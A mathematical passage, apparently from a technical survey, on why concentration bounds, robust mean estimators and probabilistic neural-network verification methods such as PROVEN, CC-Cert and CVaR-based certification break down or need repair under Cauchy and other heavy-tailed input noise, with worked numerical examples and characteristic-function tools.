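where ∇f is the gradient, so the variance is at most L². A stronger relative, the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, bounds the MGF of f(N) in a similar way, and a Chernoff bound then gives the theorem above. No such inequality can hold for Cauchy noise, even with a large constant on the right. Let f(x) equal x between −A and A and stay flat outside. Its squared slope is never more than 1, but under standard Cauchy noise its variance is about 4A/π − 1. This is 126 at A = 100 and grows without limit.

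Recent theory still relies on the Gaussian property. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) assumes that every bounded Lipschitz function of the input has sub-Gaussian fluctuations, with a size proportional to the function's maximum slope and to 1/√d for d inputs. It proves that the assumption holds for points distributed uniformly on a sphere and for Gaussian vectors with suitably scaled variance. Cauchy inputs violate the assumption, because for the function that is flat outside ±A, no single constant of proportionality works for every A.

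The dimension-free result also fails for noise with milder tails than Cauchy noise. Barthe, Cattiaux and Roberto (2005), in *Concentration for independent random variables with heavy tails*, recount an observation by Michel Talagrand. Suppose that enlarging any set that contains at least half the probability by a fixed distance h in every coordinate always increases its probability by some fixed amount, regardless of the number of inputs. Then the tails of each input must decay at least exponentially. Log-normal tails decay more slowly than that, so the result fails for log-normal noise even though all its moments exist.

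With Cauchy noise, expanding a set of probability 1/2 by a fixed distance h can leave its probability almost unchanged. Suppose n inputs have independent standard Cauchy noise, and consider the set where they are all below some level. For this set to have probability 1/2, the level must be about n/(π ln 2), or 0.46n. With a million inputs, that is about 460,000, so raising the level by h = 10 makes almost no difference to the probability.

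### What survives for Lipschitz functions

Houdré and Marchal (2004), in *On the concentration of measure phenomenon for stable and related random vectors*, proved a replacement for all alpha-stable noise with α below 2. If f has L = 1 and m is a median of f(X), then for large enough x

P(f(X) − m ≥ x) ≤ C/x^α

The bound uses the median because f(X) may have no mean. The proof splits the noise into two independent parts, one with small jumps and one with jumps longer than some R. The small-jump part has a finite MGF, so a Chernoff-type argument works for it. The large-jump part is nonzero with probability of order 1/R^α. Setting R proportional to x balances the contributions of the two parts.

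The identity function f(x) = x shows that the power of x cannot be improved, but C depends on the number of inputs. For d independent standard Cauchy inputs, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 9.5d/x, valid when x is at least 19d. At x = 19d the bound is 50%, which already follows from the definition of a median. With one input, the bound is about 30 times the true tail probability for the identity function.

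Fractional moments give a simpler alternative. Since ‖X‖ˢ is at most the sum of the |Xᵢ|ˢ when s is below 1, a network with L = 1 satisfies

P(|f(X) − f(0)| ≥ x) ≤ d / (xˢ cos(πs/2))

For two inputs and x = 100, the fractional bound gives about 16%, while the bound from Houdré and Marchal's constants gives 19% on each side of the median m. The fractional bound is tighter until x reaches the tens of thousands. It also centres on f(0), which takes one run of the network to compute, whereas m is usually unknown. *Median, Concentration and Fluctuations for Lévy Processes* therefore estimates the size of the median itself.

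Other researchers have modified the Poincaré inequality. In a *weighted* Poincaré inequality, slope counts for more when it occurs far from the centre:

Var(f(X)) ≤ C·E[‖∇f(X)‖²(1 + ‖X‖²)]

Bobkov and Ledoux (2009) proved this in *Weighted Poincaré-type inequalities for Cauchy and other convex measures* for densities proportional to (1 + ‖x‖²)^(−β) in n dimensions, with β ≥ n. The constant in their main theorem becomes infinite at n = β = 1, which is the standard Cauchy distribution. Cattiaux, Gozlan and colleagues (2008) cover that case with a different method in *Functional inequalities for heavy tails distributions and application to isoperimetry*, but without an explicit constant. *Poincaré inequalities and integrated curvature-dimension criterion for generalised Cauchy and convex measures* (2023) obtains exact constants for a range of β that includes that case.

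For the standard Cauchy the best constant is C = 4. The weight 1 + x² also cancels the denominator of the density, which leaves a remarkably simple formula:

Var(f(X)) ≤ (4/π) ∫ f′(x)² dx

The integral is finite if the network's output levels off on both sides. For example, let f rise linearly from 0 at x = −50 to 1 at x = 50 and stay flat elsewhere. Its variance is then at most 0.0127, so Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that f reaches 0 or 1 to 5.1%, while the true probability is 1.3%. If the network keeps a non-zero slope for arbitrarily large inputs, the integral is infinite and the inequality gives no bound.

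Bobkov and Ledoux also derived tail bounds for Lipschitz functions. The bounds are Gaussian at short distances, then exponential, and finally polynomial, but they require the weight 1 + ‖x‖² to have a finite mean. The stated result assumes β ≥ n + 1, though they note that β ≥ c(n + 1) is enough for any c between 1/2 and 1, with worse constants. The n-dimensional Cauchy distribution has β = (n + 1)/2, which corresponds to the excluded case c = 1/2.

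There is a further limit on what a weighted inequality can achieve. As Cattiaux and colleagues point out, it carries over from one input to any number of independent inputs with the same constant. Since the true fluctuations grow with the number of inputs, the inequality cannot describe them fully. A *weak* Poincaré inequality can:

Var(f(X)) ≤ b(s)·E‖∇f(X)‖² + s·(sup f − inf f)²

This holds for every s between 0 and 1/4, and b(s) grows as s shrinks. Barthe and colleagues show that b(s) is proportional to 1/s² for a single input with a Cauchy-like tail, and that b(s/n) replaces b(s) when there are n independent inputs.

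They then apply the inequality to one slice of the output at a time, which gives tail bounds even for unbounded functions. Each slice is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as f goes from k − 1 to k, so its range is 1. For Cauchy-like tails and L = 1, the probability that f differs from its median by more than tn is at most a constant times ln(t)/t. A matching example shows that this bound can be improved by at most the logarithmic factor.

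These results all use a single worst-case slope. In *Variations and extensions of the Gaussian concentration inequality, Part II*, Fresen (2022) proves bounds around the median for independent inputs with power-law tails, using the local slope at each point. Local slopes suit ReLU networks better, since these networks may be steep near typical inputs and flat far away.

### Robust estimates of the mean

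Statisticians have developed estimators that cope with outliers much better than the ordinary average does. The simplest is the *median of means*, which splits n readings into k blocks of m, averages each block and takes the median of the k averages. Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof that it works when the variance is finite:

1. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2σ/√m of the mean with probability at least 3/4.
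2. The median can be further off than this only if at least half the blocks are.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, that happens with probability at most exp(−k/8).

Median-of-means splits n samples into k blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. With k = 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, its error is at most σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, where σ is the standard deviation of the samples. For the ordinary average, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only σ/√(nδ). At δ = one in a million, the bounds are about 21σ/√n for median-of-means and 1,000σ/√n for the ordinary average.

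Olivier Catoni's estimator smoothly reduces the influence of outliers. The ordinary average is the value y for which the differences Xᵢ − y sum to zero. Catoni passes each difference through a function that grows only logarithmically, then solves for y. With finite variance, the estimator's error is close to σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), and the constant √2 is the best possible. In *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, van Parys and Zwart (2026) show how to construct optimal estimators of this type for other moment conditions, and recover the same √2 for finite variance. They assume that the noise has mean zero, which excludes Cauchy noise.

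A *trimmed mean* drops or caps the most extreme readings before averaging. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that uses half the data to set the caps, then applies them to the other half and averages it. Their proof requires a finite variance to show that capping changes the expected value only slightly.

Infinite variance is not fatal to such methods, provided that v = E|X − μ|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1. The median of means then has an error of order

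v^(1/(1+ε)) · (ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

and no estimator can do better by more than a constant factor across all such distributions. As ε shrinks, the cost rises steeply:

| ε | Error shrinks like | Increase in n for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 100 |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | n^(−1/11) | 10¹¹ |
| 0.01 | n^(−1/101) | 10¹⁰¹ |

The lower limit comes from a pair of distributions that are hard to tell apart. One takes a large value c with probability q and is otherwise zero, and the other is the same with −c in place of c. Their means are qc and −qc. If q is around 1/n, a sample of n points can easily contain only zeros, which makes it impossible to determine which distribution produced it. The moment condition allows c to be about (v/q)^(1/(1+ε)), so each mean is about v^(1/(1+ε)) q^(ε/(1+ε)) from zero. At ε = 0 this distance equals v for every q, so more data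 does not reduce the gap between the means.

For alpha-stable noise with α = 1.5, ε can be anything below 0.5. The ordinary average converges at about the rate in the table, so the advantage of a robust estimator is its reliability. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) finds that the error bound for the ordinary average grows as a power of 1/δ, while the bound for the median of means and the truncated mean grows only as a power of ln(1/δ). If δ falls from 10% to 0.01%, the ordinary average's error at α = 1.5 grows about 100-fold, while the robust bound at ε near 0.5 grows by about 60%.

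*On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) extends the infinite-variance result to data in which an adversary has altered a fraction *a* of the readings, up to 40%. The corruption adds an error proportional to *a*^(ε/(1+ε)), which does not shrink as n grows. When 1% of readings are corrupted, this factor is 0.1 at ε = 1 and 0.66 at ε = 0.1.

All of these results assume that the mean exists, even those for heavy-tailed distributions. *Sharp Concentration Results for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2020) covers sums of variables with tails heavier than exponential but requires each to have a finite expected value. Cauchy noise has no mean, so there is nothing for a mean estimator to estimate. A symmetrically trimmed mean of Cauchy readings does settle near x₀, but only because the distribution is symmetric about x₀. A ReLU removes that symmetry,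 so the trimmed mean depends on how much is trimmed, and no amount is correct. For max(0, X), it is about 1.1 without the top 1% of outputs and 2.6 without the top 0.01%.

### The sample median

The centre x₀ is also the median of the noise, and the sample median estimates it well. For large n, the error of a sample median is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/(2ψ(x₀)√n), where ψ is the density. The Cauchy density at its centre is 1/(πγ), so this equals

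πγ/(2√n)

or 0.157 for 100 standard Cauchy readings. The error shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate, and four times as much data halves it. With the best possible estimator, the same precision would take about 81% as many readings.

The sample median works because it depends on counts rather than sizes. It can exceed x₀ + c only if at least half the readings do, and a reading of 10⁹ counts no more than a reading just above the threshold. Each reading either exceeds the threshold or doesn't, so Hoeffding's inequality applies:

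P(|sample median − x₀| > c) ≤ 2 exp(−2n(arctan(c/γ)/π)²)

With 100 standard Cauchy readings, the median has at most a 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ probability of being off by more than 1, while the average of the same readings is off by more than 1 half the time.

The median of means also converges to x₀ for Cauchy noise, but it uses the data inefficiently. Each block average has the same standard Cauchy noise as a single reading, so the median of k block averages is only as accurate as the median of k readings. With 2,400 readings in 24 blocks, the typical error is about 0.32, compared with 0.032 for the median of all 2,400 readings.

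*Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) avoids this waste by reversing the two steps, taking the median of each block first and then averaging the medians. It proves that if symmetric noise satisfies P(|X| > y) ≤ 1/y^α, the median of m readings is within 4^(1/α) of zero with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−m/8). This bound requires no moments. The average of the medians converges because a median has lighter tails than the individual readings. For Cauchy noise, the median of three readings has a finite mean, and the median of five has a finite variance.

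## Network verification methods that rely on mean and variance

Several methods for verifying a network under random noise start from the mean and covariance of the input, but a Cauchy input has neither. Pilipovsky and colleagues say that three earlier methods "would not work" for such inputs, and they are right about two. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) needs these moments, although it uses them in only one step, which is easy to replace. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) fails mainly because it needs bounded noise. They are wrong about *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021), which uses moments of a classifier's probability scores. These moments exist whatever the noise because the scores lie between 0 and 1.

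### Confidence ellipsoids

Fazlyab and colleagues start from the mean μ of the input vector X and its covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. Their argument has three steps:

1. Find an ellipsoid that contains X with probability at least 1 − p.
2. Find another ellipsoid that contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the first.
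3. Check that the output ellipsoid lies inside the safe set S. If it does, the network meets the chance constraint.

The moments enter at step 1. The quantity (X − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) is the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Its expected value is d, the number of inputs, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds d/p with probability at most p. The input ellipsoid is therefore

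(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ d/p

For Gaussian input, a chi-squared quantile replaces d/p and gives a smaller ellipsoid.

Step 2 is deterministic. It uses the fact that y = max(0, x) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y² = xy. Fazlyab and colleagues take a weighted sum of these conditions and search for weights that prove an ellipsoid contains all the outputs. The search is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. They tested networks with two Gaussian inputs, one hidden layer of up to 50 neurons and two outputs, and compared the 95% output ellipsoid with 10,000 sampled outputs.

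Cauchy input has no covariance matrix Σ, so step 1 fails as published. But steps 2 and 3 work for any ellipsoid that contains X with probability at least 1 − p, however the user found it. For two independent standard Cauchy inputs, the probability of landing more than R from the centre is close to 4/(πR), so a disc of radius 25.5 contains about 95% of the distribution. Fazlyab and colleagues' program could take that disc as its input.

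The drawback is that the region is large. The table gives the radius of a ball that contains the input with 95% probability. The inputs are independent and have unit variance, or unit scale in the Cauchy case.

| Number of inputs | Gaussian | Any distribution with finite variance | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 25.5 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 image) | 29 | 125 | about 10,000 |

The Cauchy radius grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the other two grow roughly with the square root of that number. A bigger region also makes step 2 less precise. Fazlyab and colleagues can tighten the ReLU conditions for a neuron whose input stays on one side of zero throughout the region, but few neurons will meet that condition over a ball of radius 10,000. The repaired method would still be sound, but it would probably certify very little for images.

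### Worst-case conditional value-at-risk

A chance constraint limits how often a network fails, but not how badly. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst share ε of cases, where the loss L is positive if the output is unsafe. It equals the smallest value, over all numbers β, of

β + E[max(0, L − β)]/ε

If the CVaR is at most zero, the probability of an unsafe output is at most ε, so a CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint with p = ε.

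Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, adds CVaR to Fazlyab and colleagues' framework. The user supplies the input's mean μ and covariance Σ, and the guarantee covers every distribution with that mean and covariance. For a quadratic loss, the largest CVaR over these distributions depends only on μ and Σ, and a semidefinite program computes it. The ReLU conditions then turn a CVaR bound on the input into one on the output.

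Kishida proves that the stricter CVaR condition gives the same limit as Fazlyab and colleagues' method in one important case, when the input region is an ellipsoid shaped by Σ. With p = ε, both limits are d/ε. Both methods also have the same worst-case distribution, which puts probability ε on the shell where the squared distance is d/ε and the rest at the mean. Kishida's method is more general mainly because it also accepts other input shapes, such as regions with flat faces.

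The method fails for Cauchy input because no Σ exists. Replacing the ellipsoid would not be enough here, because the CVaR itself can be infinite. If the output is standard Cauchy and large values are bad, the average of the worst 5% is the integral for the mean, restricted to outputs above the 95% quantile and divided by 0.05. This integral still diverges logarithmically, as it does for every other ε, so the CVaR is infinite. The same is true of a ReLU network with Cauchy input if its output keeps rising for arbitrarily large inputs. If the output instead saturates, the CVaR is finite but depends as much on the saturation point as on the noise. The average of the worst 5% is about 39 if the output saturates at 1,000, and about 83 if it saturates at a million.

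Kishida reports that the method handles "heavy-tailed distributions", but uses the term in a weaker sense, since every distribution in the experiments had a prescribed covariance and therefore a finite variance. Kishida does not give the degrees of freedom of the Student's t distribution, but they must be above 2 for its variance to be finite.

The main experiment used 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons that classified 98% of test images correctly. Kishida computed the mean and covariance of the images labelled "6", then generated inputs from six distributions with the same mean and covariance. The margin is the network's score for "6" minus its highest score for any other digit.

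| Distribution | Share classified as "6" | Average margin | Average of the lowest 20% of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Normal | 100% | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Power law | 97.3% | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| Lognormal | 98.6% | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Weibull | 98.5% | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Student's t | 94.3% | 5.8 | −0.1 |

The t distribution did worst even though its mean and covariance matched the others, so those two quantities leave out much that affects the result. The method's guarantee is meant to cover all distributions with that mean and covariance at ε = 0.2. The negative margin does not contradict the theorem, because the guarantee applies to a quadratic function of the network's outputs rather than to the margin, but it matters to users who rely on the margin.

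### Moment matching

Moment matching is a cheaper approach that replaces each layer's output by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Suppose a neuron's input z has mean m and standard deviation s. If z is Gaussian, then

- the mean of max(0, z) is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)
- the mean of its square is (m² + s²)Φ(m/s) + msφ(m/s)

where Φ and φ are the standard Gaussian distribution function and density. These give the variance of the neuron's output. The method then treats that output as Gaussian, multiplies by the next weight matrix and repeats. At the last layer, the user reads the safety probability from the final Gaussian.

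The output of a ReLU is not Gaussian, so matching a Gaussian to its mean and variance gives an approximation rather than a bound. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, criticise this method for having no correctness guarantee. The problem appears even with a single neuron, f(x) = max(0, x), and a standard Gaussian input, where the output has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. If outputs above 3 are unsafe, the matched Gaussian gives a failure probability of about 4 in a million, but the true probability is 1,350 in a million, more than 300 times higher.

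A Cauchy input has no mean or variance for the method to pass through the first layer. Using sample moments instead would again hide the problem. With 10,000 standard Cauchy inputs, the sample standard deviation of max(0, X) is typically about 59 and the sample mean about 3. A Gaussian with these moments has about a 45% probability of exceeding 10, while the true probability is 3.2%. Its probability of exceeding 1,000 is practically zero, while the true probability is 0.03%. More data makes the first error worse, since the sample standard deviation keeps growing and pushes the estimate towards 50%.

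### Wasserstein distance

Figueiredo and colleagues replace the input distribution by a finite set of points and keep track of the error. They measure the error with the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the cost of moving probability from one distribution to another. Let X have distribution P and Y have distribution Q, and let the two depend on each other in whatever way keeps them closest. For an order ρ ≥ 1, the distance is

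W_ρ(P, Q) = (smallest possible E‖X − Y‖^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The method divides the input space into N regions, picks a point in each, and assigns it the region's probability. Running the network on these points gives an approximate output distribution. If the network is L-Lipschitz, the distance between the approximate and true output distributions is at most L times the distance between the approximate and true input distributions. Figueiredo and colleagues obtain tighter bounds, allow piecewise Lipschitz functions, and cover every input distribution within a given distance of a nominal one. They also show that a suitable choice of points makes the approximation error arbitrarily small. Their tests include standard control problems and a ten-dimensional neural network model.

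Markov's inequality converts a small distance into a safety guarantee. If W₁ between the two output distributions is at most w, the true and approximate outputs can be paired so that they differ by more than r with probability at most w/r. The safety probability is then at least p − w/r, where p is the probability that the approximate output is in S and more than r from its boundary.

The moment enters in the definition of the distance, because Figueiredo and colleagues consider only distributions for which E‖X‖^ρ is finite. This is not a technicality that a better proof could avoid. Let X be Cauchy, and let Y take values in any finite set of points, all between −M and M. However X and Y depend on each other,

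E|X − Y| ≥ E|X| − M = ∞

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 or higher from a Cauchy distribution to any distribution on a finite set of points is infinite. This is because the outermost regions assigned to those points extend to infinity and always contain too much of the Cauchy distribution too far from their points.

Noise with α between 1 and 2 has a finite mean, so the method can work at order 1, but not order 2, for the radar and shrimp noise described earlier. For Cauchy noise, one could replace the distance |x − y| with |x − y|^s, where s is below 1. This distance has a finite average, and an L-Lipschitz network multiplies it by at most L^s. The guarantee would be weaker, with w/r^s in place of w/r, and Figueiredo and colleagues' theorems would need new proofs.

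### PROVEN

Weng and colleagues build PROVEN on existing worst-case verifiers. Let g(x) be a classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for some other class, so that g(x) > 0 means the network prefers the correct one. For a box that extends r on each side of a nominal input x₀, these verifiers produce a linear function that never exceeds g inside the box:

A·x + b ≤ g(x)

If the noisy input X always stays in the box, then P(g(X) > 0) is at least P(A·X + b > 0). The second probability is much easier to compute because A·X is a weighted sum of the inputs.

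Weng and colleagues offer several ways to compute it. For independent inputs that are symmetric about x₀ and stay in the box, they use Hoeffding's inequality. Writing m for the value of A·x₀ + b, and assuming it is positive, they get

P(g(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−m² / (2r²‖A‖²))

For Gaussian inputs, they use the Gaussian distribution function of the sum. For a few independent inputs, they suggest finding the density of the sum directly by convolving the densities of the separate terms.

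The convolution route needs no moments at all. For independent Cauchy inputs it even has a simple answer. If input i has centre x₀ᵢ and scale γᵢ, then A·X + b is Cauchy with centre m and scale s = Σ|Aᵢ|γᵢ, and

P(A·X + b > 0) = 1/2 + arctan(m/s)/π

PROVEN fails under Cauchy noise because its linear bound holds only inside the box, and the noise falls outside any box too often. The lack of moments does not itself make the method fail.

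Gaussian noise leaves the box too. Weng and colleagues deal with this by limiting the standard deviation to about r/3, which keeps 99.7% of the noise inside. But for independent noise that figure applies to one input at a time. With 784 pixels, the whole image stays in the box only about 12% of the time, so the Gaussian formula is not sound on its own. The fix is to subtract the probability of leaving the box:

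P(g(X) > 0) ≥ P(A·X + b > 0) − P(X outside the box)

This inequality also holds for Cauchy noise, but keeping all 784 pixels in the box with probability 95% requires γ below about r/9,700. In Weng and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the largest r certified at 99.99% for a fully connected ReLU network was 0.056, on a scale where the full range from black to white is 1. At that r, γ would have to be below about 6 millionths of the range. A larger box would allow more noise but loosen the linear bound.

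PROVEN also benefits from cancellation between inputs, which Cauchy noise does not provide. Suppose all 784 weights equal a, and each pixel's noise is between −r and r. In the worst case the noise moves A·X by 784ar, but by Hoeffding's inequality it lowers A·X by more than 120ar with probability at most 0.01%. Cancellation let Weng and colleagues certify a radius 1.8 times the worst-case one for their best fully connected ReLU network, and 3.5 times for one convolutional network. The ratio was only about 1.1 for a seven-layer network on colour photographs, and they suspect this is because linear bounds become looser in deeper networks. If each pixel's noise is instead Cauchy with scale γ, the scales add, so the sum has scale 784aγ. The 0.01% quantile lies about 3,200 scales from the centre, so the corresponding limit is about 2.5 million aγ.

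Pilipovsky and colleagues' criticism of PROVEN is therefore fair for the published formulas, which cover only bounded and Gaussian noise. The reason they give is that the input has no moments, but this is not the main reason.

### CC-Cert and bounded scores

Pautov and colleagues designed CC-Cert to estimate how often randomly altering an image changes its predicted class. The classifier outputs a probability for each class. Let h be half the gap between the two largest probabilities for the original image, and let Z be the largest change in any class's probability after the alteration. If Z is less than h, no other class can overtake the most probable one, so the prediction stays the same. The probability that the prediction changes is therefore at most P(Z ≥ h), which CC-Cert limits with a Chernoff bound.

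That bound uses E[exp(tZ)], the MGF of Z rather than of the input. Since Z is between 0 and 1, E[exp(tZ)] is at most exp(t) for any noise distribution, including Cauchy. A Cauchy error of a billion may change the prediction completely, but it cannot move a probability by more than 1. Pilipovsky and colleagues' claim is therefore wrong for CC-Cert. Pautov and colleagues tested image changes such as rotation, blurring and brightness rather than added noise, but the Chernoff bound does not depend on that choice.

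The weak point of CC-Cert is how it estimates the MGF. For each image, Pautov and colleagues draw 200 random changes, average exp(tZ) for 500 values of t, and keep the smallest resulting bound. They repeat this 30 times, take the largest of the 30 bounds and divide it by δ = 0.9. With n draws per repetition and k repetitions, they prove that the final figure is too low with probability less than

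(1 + n(1 − δ)²/C²)^(−k)

where C is the standard deviation of exp(tZ) divided by its mean. They assume that C is about 1, which makes this probability about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

That assumption can be badly wrong when failures are rare. Suppose the random change leaves the scores alone 99.99% of the time and flips the prediction completely the other 0.01%. There is a 55% chance that none of the 6,000 draws produces a flip. In that case every observed Z is zero, and the method gives a failure probability of practically zero when the true figure is 1 in 10,000. For large t, C is about 100 in this example, and the formula guarantees only that the probability of the bound being too low is at most 99.4%.

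The published results may show the same problem. For combined scaling and brightness changes, Pautov and colleagues certified 10.4% of colour photographs as having a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰, but only 10.2% were classified correctly at every setting on a test grid. For handwritten digits, the figures were 13.4% and 13.0%. If the two figures for each dataset come from the same 500 images, at least one certified image in each dataset failed at a grid setting. Nearby settings would normally fail too, so that image's failure probability is unlikely to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

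Cauchy noise is likely to make such misses more common. For example, a network with one noisy input might fail only when the noise exceeds a threshold, which happens with probability 0.01%. In 6,000 Gaussian draws, about 21 would reach at least three-quarters of the threshold, and their effect on the scores could serve as a warning. With Cauchy noise, the expected number is 0.8. CC-Cert is still used despite this weakness. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), for example, applies it to compressed networks. Counting failures directly avoids the assumption about C but needs many more samples to certify very small probabilities.

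A bounded output score has finite moments of every order, even if the input has none. Hoeffding's inequality and Chernoff bounds therefore apply to the score, and its CVaR is finite. This helps with classifiers, which usually convert raw scores into probabilities as their final step. It is less helpful for a controller whose output is a physical quantity, because capping a commanded force in the analysis does not cap it in the machine.

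Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that sounds as if it should fail for Cauchy noise, since it uses the mean squared error. They assume Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, scaled to the spread of each input feature. They add noise to a test set, compute the network's mean squared error over that set, and repeat many times. Their measure is the smallest θ for which

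P(mean squared error ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

with α = 0.05 in their experiments. The "mean" here is an average over a finite test set, not an expected value over the noise, so θ is an ordinary quantile and exists for any noise. For classifiers, Levene and Harris use the Brier score, a squared error between predicted probabilities and the true class, which they scale to lie between 0 and 1.

For a network with unbounded output, though, θ would be hard to interpret under Cauchy noise. If a network returns its input unchanged and the test set has 31 points, the size of their smallest data sets, then with independent noise on each point θ is about 1.45σ² for Gaussian noise and about 5,000γ² for Cauchy noise. As the test set grows, θ settles towards σ² under Gaussian noise, but under Cauchy noise it grows in proportion to the number of test points, so a larger test set would make the same network look less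 robust.

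## What characteristic functions keep when moments do not exist

The *characteristic function* (CF) of a random variable X is

φ(t) = E[exp(itX)] = E[cos(tX)] + i·E[sin(tX)]

for real t, where i is the square root of −1. It always exists because |exp(itX)| = 1. A reading of a billion contributes a point on the unit circle, and so does a reading of 0.1. The MGF has no such guarantee, because exp(tX) has no upper limit.

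The CF also determines the whole distribution, so an engineer can calculate with CFs and convert the result back to a probability. For linear operations, the calculation is short and exact, even if the noise has no mean.

### The corner at zero

The Gaussian and Cauchy CFs are

- Gaussian: exp(iμt − σ²t²/2)
- Cauchy: exp(ix₀t − γ|t|)

The characteristic functions of a Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution centred at zero are both real and peak at φ(0) = 1. The Gaussian curve has a rounded top, while the Cauchy curve has a corner, with slope γ on the left and −γ on the right. For small t, tX is far from zero only if X is large, so the shape of φ near t = 0 reflects the tails of X.

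If E|X|ᵏ is finite, the k-th derivative of φ at zero exists and equals iᵏE[Xᵏ]. A finite mean would therefore give φ a slope at zero, and the Cauchy CF has none. Pilipovsky and colleagues use this argument to show that their inputs have no moments. The converse depends on whether k is even or odd:

- For even k, if the k-th derivative exists at zero, then the k-th moment and all lower ones are finite.
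- For odd k, the derivative guarantees only the moments up to k − 1.

The difference comes from cancellation. For k = 2, the relevant quantity is

(2 − φ(h) − φ(−h))/h² = E[2(1 − cos(hX))/h²]

The expression inside the expectation is never negative and approaches X² as h shrinks, so if the left side stays bounded, E[X²] must be finite. For k = 1, the corresponding expression contains sin(hX)/h, whose positive and negative values can cancel. If X is symmetric and P(|X| > x) falls like 1/(x ln x), its CF has slope zero at t = 0 and the average of many readings converges to zero, but X has no mean. *On Derivatives of Characteristic Functions* (Wolfe, 1975) constructs, for odd k, CFs whose k-th derivative exists at zero but not at certain points arbitrarily close to it.

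The shape near zero also gives a tail bound that needs no moments. For any u > 0,

P(|X| ≥ 2/u) ≤ (1/u) ∫ (1 − φ(t)) dt

with the integral running from −u to u. To prove it, carry out the integral for a single value of X. The result is 2(1 − sin(uX)/(uX)), which is never negative and is at least 1 when |X| ≥ 2/u. The bound is therefore Markov's inequality applied to a bounded function of X. For a standard Cauchy variable it limits the probability of a value beyond ±100 to 2.0%. The true figure is 0.64%, and the best bound from fractional moments was 8.1%.

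### Rules for linear layers

The calculations below use four rules.

1. **Shift and scale.** The CF of aX + b is exp(ibt)φ(at).
2. **Independent sums.** If X and Y are independent, the CF of X + Y is the product of their CFs.
3. **Uniqueness.** Two variables with the same CF have the same distribution.
4. **Inversion.** At every x where the distribution function F is continuous,

F(x) = 1/2 − (1/π) ∫ Im[exp(−itx)φ(t)]/t dt

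Here Im is the imaginary part, and the integral runs from 0 to ∞. This is the Gil-Pelaez formula, which Pilipovsky and colleagues write in an equivalent form using a Hilbert transform.

The CF of a random vector X is φ(t) = E[exp(it·X)], where t is a vector of the same dimension. A linear layer WX + b then has the CF exp(it·b)φ(Wᵀt). This joint CF matters because neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so their outputs can be dependent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent standard Cauchy variables, and let Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₁ − X₂. Each has scale 2. Their sum is 2X₁, which also has scale 2, but multiplying their separate CFs would give a scale of 4, because that step assumes Y₁ and Y₂ are independent. The joint CF gives the correct scale because it includes their dependence.

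For alpha-stable noise, the rules lead to a simple formula for the scale of a weighted sum. A symmetric alpha-stable variable with centre δ and scale γ has the CF

exp(iδt − γ^α|t|^α)

Let Xⱼ be independent variables of this kind with the same α. By the first two rules, the CF of Σ aⱼXⱼ is

exp(i(Σ aⱼδⱼ)t − (Σ |aⱼ|^α γⱼ^α)|t|^α)

This has the same form as before, so the sum is also alpha-stable, with centre Σ aⱼδⱼ and scale

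(Σ |aⱼ|^α γⱼ^α)^(1/α)

At α = 2 this is the square root of a sum of squares, with γ = σ/√2. At α = 1 it is Σ|aⱼ|γⱼ, the formula used earlier to extend PROVEN to Cauchy inputs.

The tail index therefore determines how much the output scale increases when weight is spread over many inputs. The table gives the output scale for 784 inputs of scale 1 under two sets of weights, each with squares that sum to 1.

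| α | One weight of 1, the rest zero | All weights 1/28 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 1 (Cauchy) | 1 | 28 |

To protect a linear layer against Cauchy noise, a designer should limit the sum of the absolute weights. Limiting the sum of their squares, as common training penalties do, still allows the 28-fold increase shown in the last row.

If the inputs have different tail indices, their sum is not alpha-stable, but the product rule still works. For example, if a sensor has Gaussian noise plus independent Cauchy spikes, the total noise has CF exp(−σ²t²/2 − γ|t|). It follows the Voigt distribution, which physicists use to describe spectral lines. Hansen and Tong (2026), in *Exact Likelihood Inference and Robust Filtering for Gauss-Cauchy Convolution Models*, express its density through the scaled complementary error function, a standard special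 function. They also obtain exact derivatives of the likelihood, so fitting σ and γ to data requires no numerical integration.

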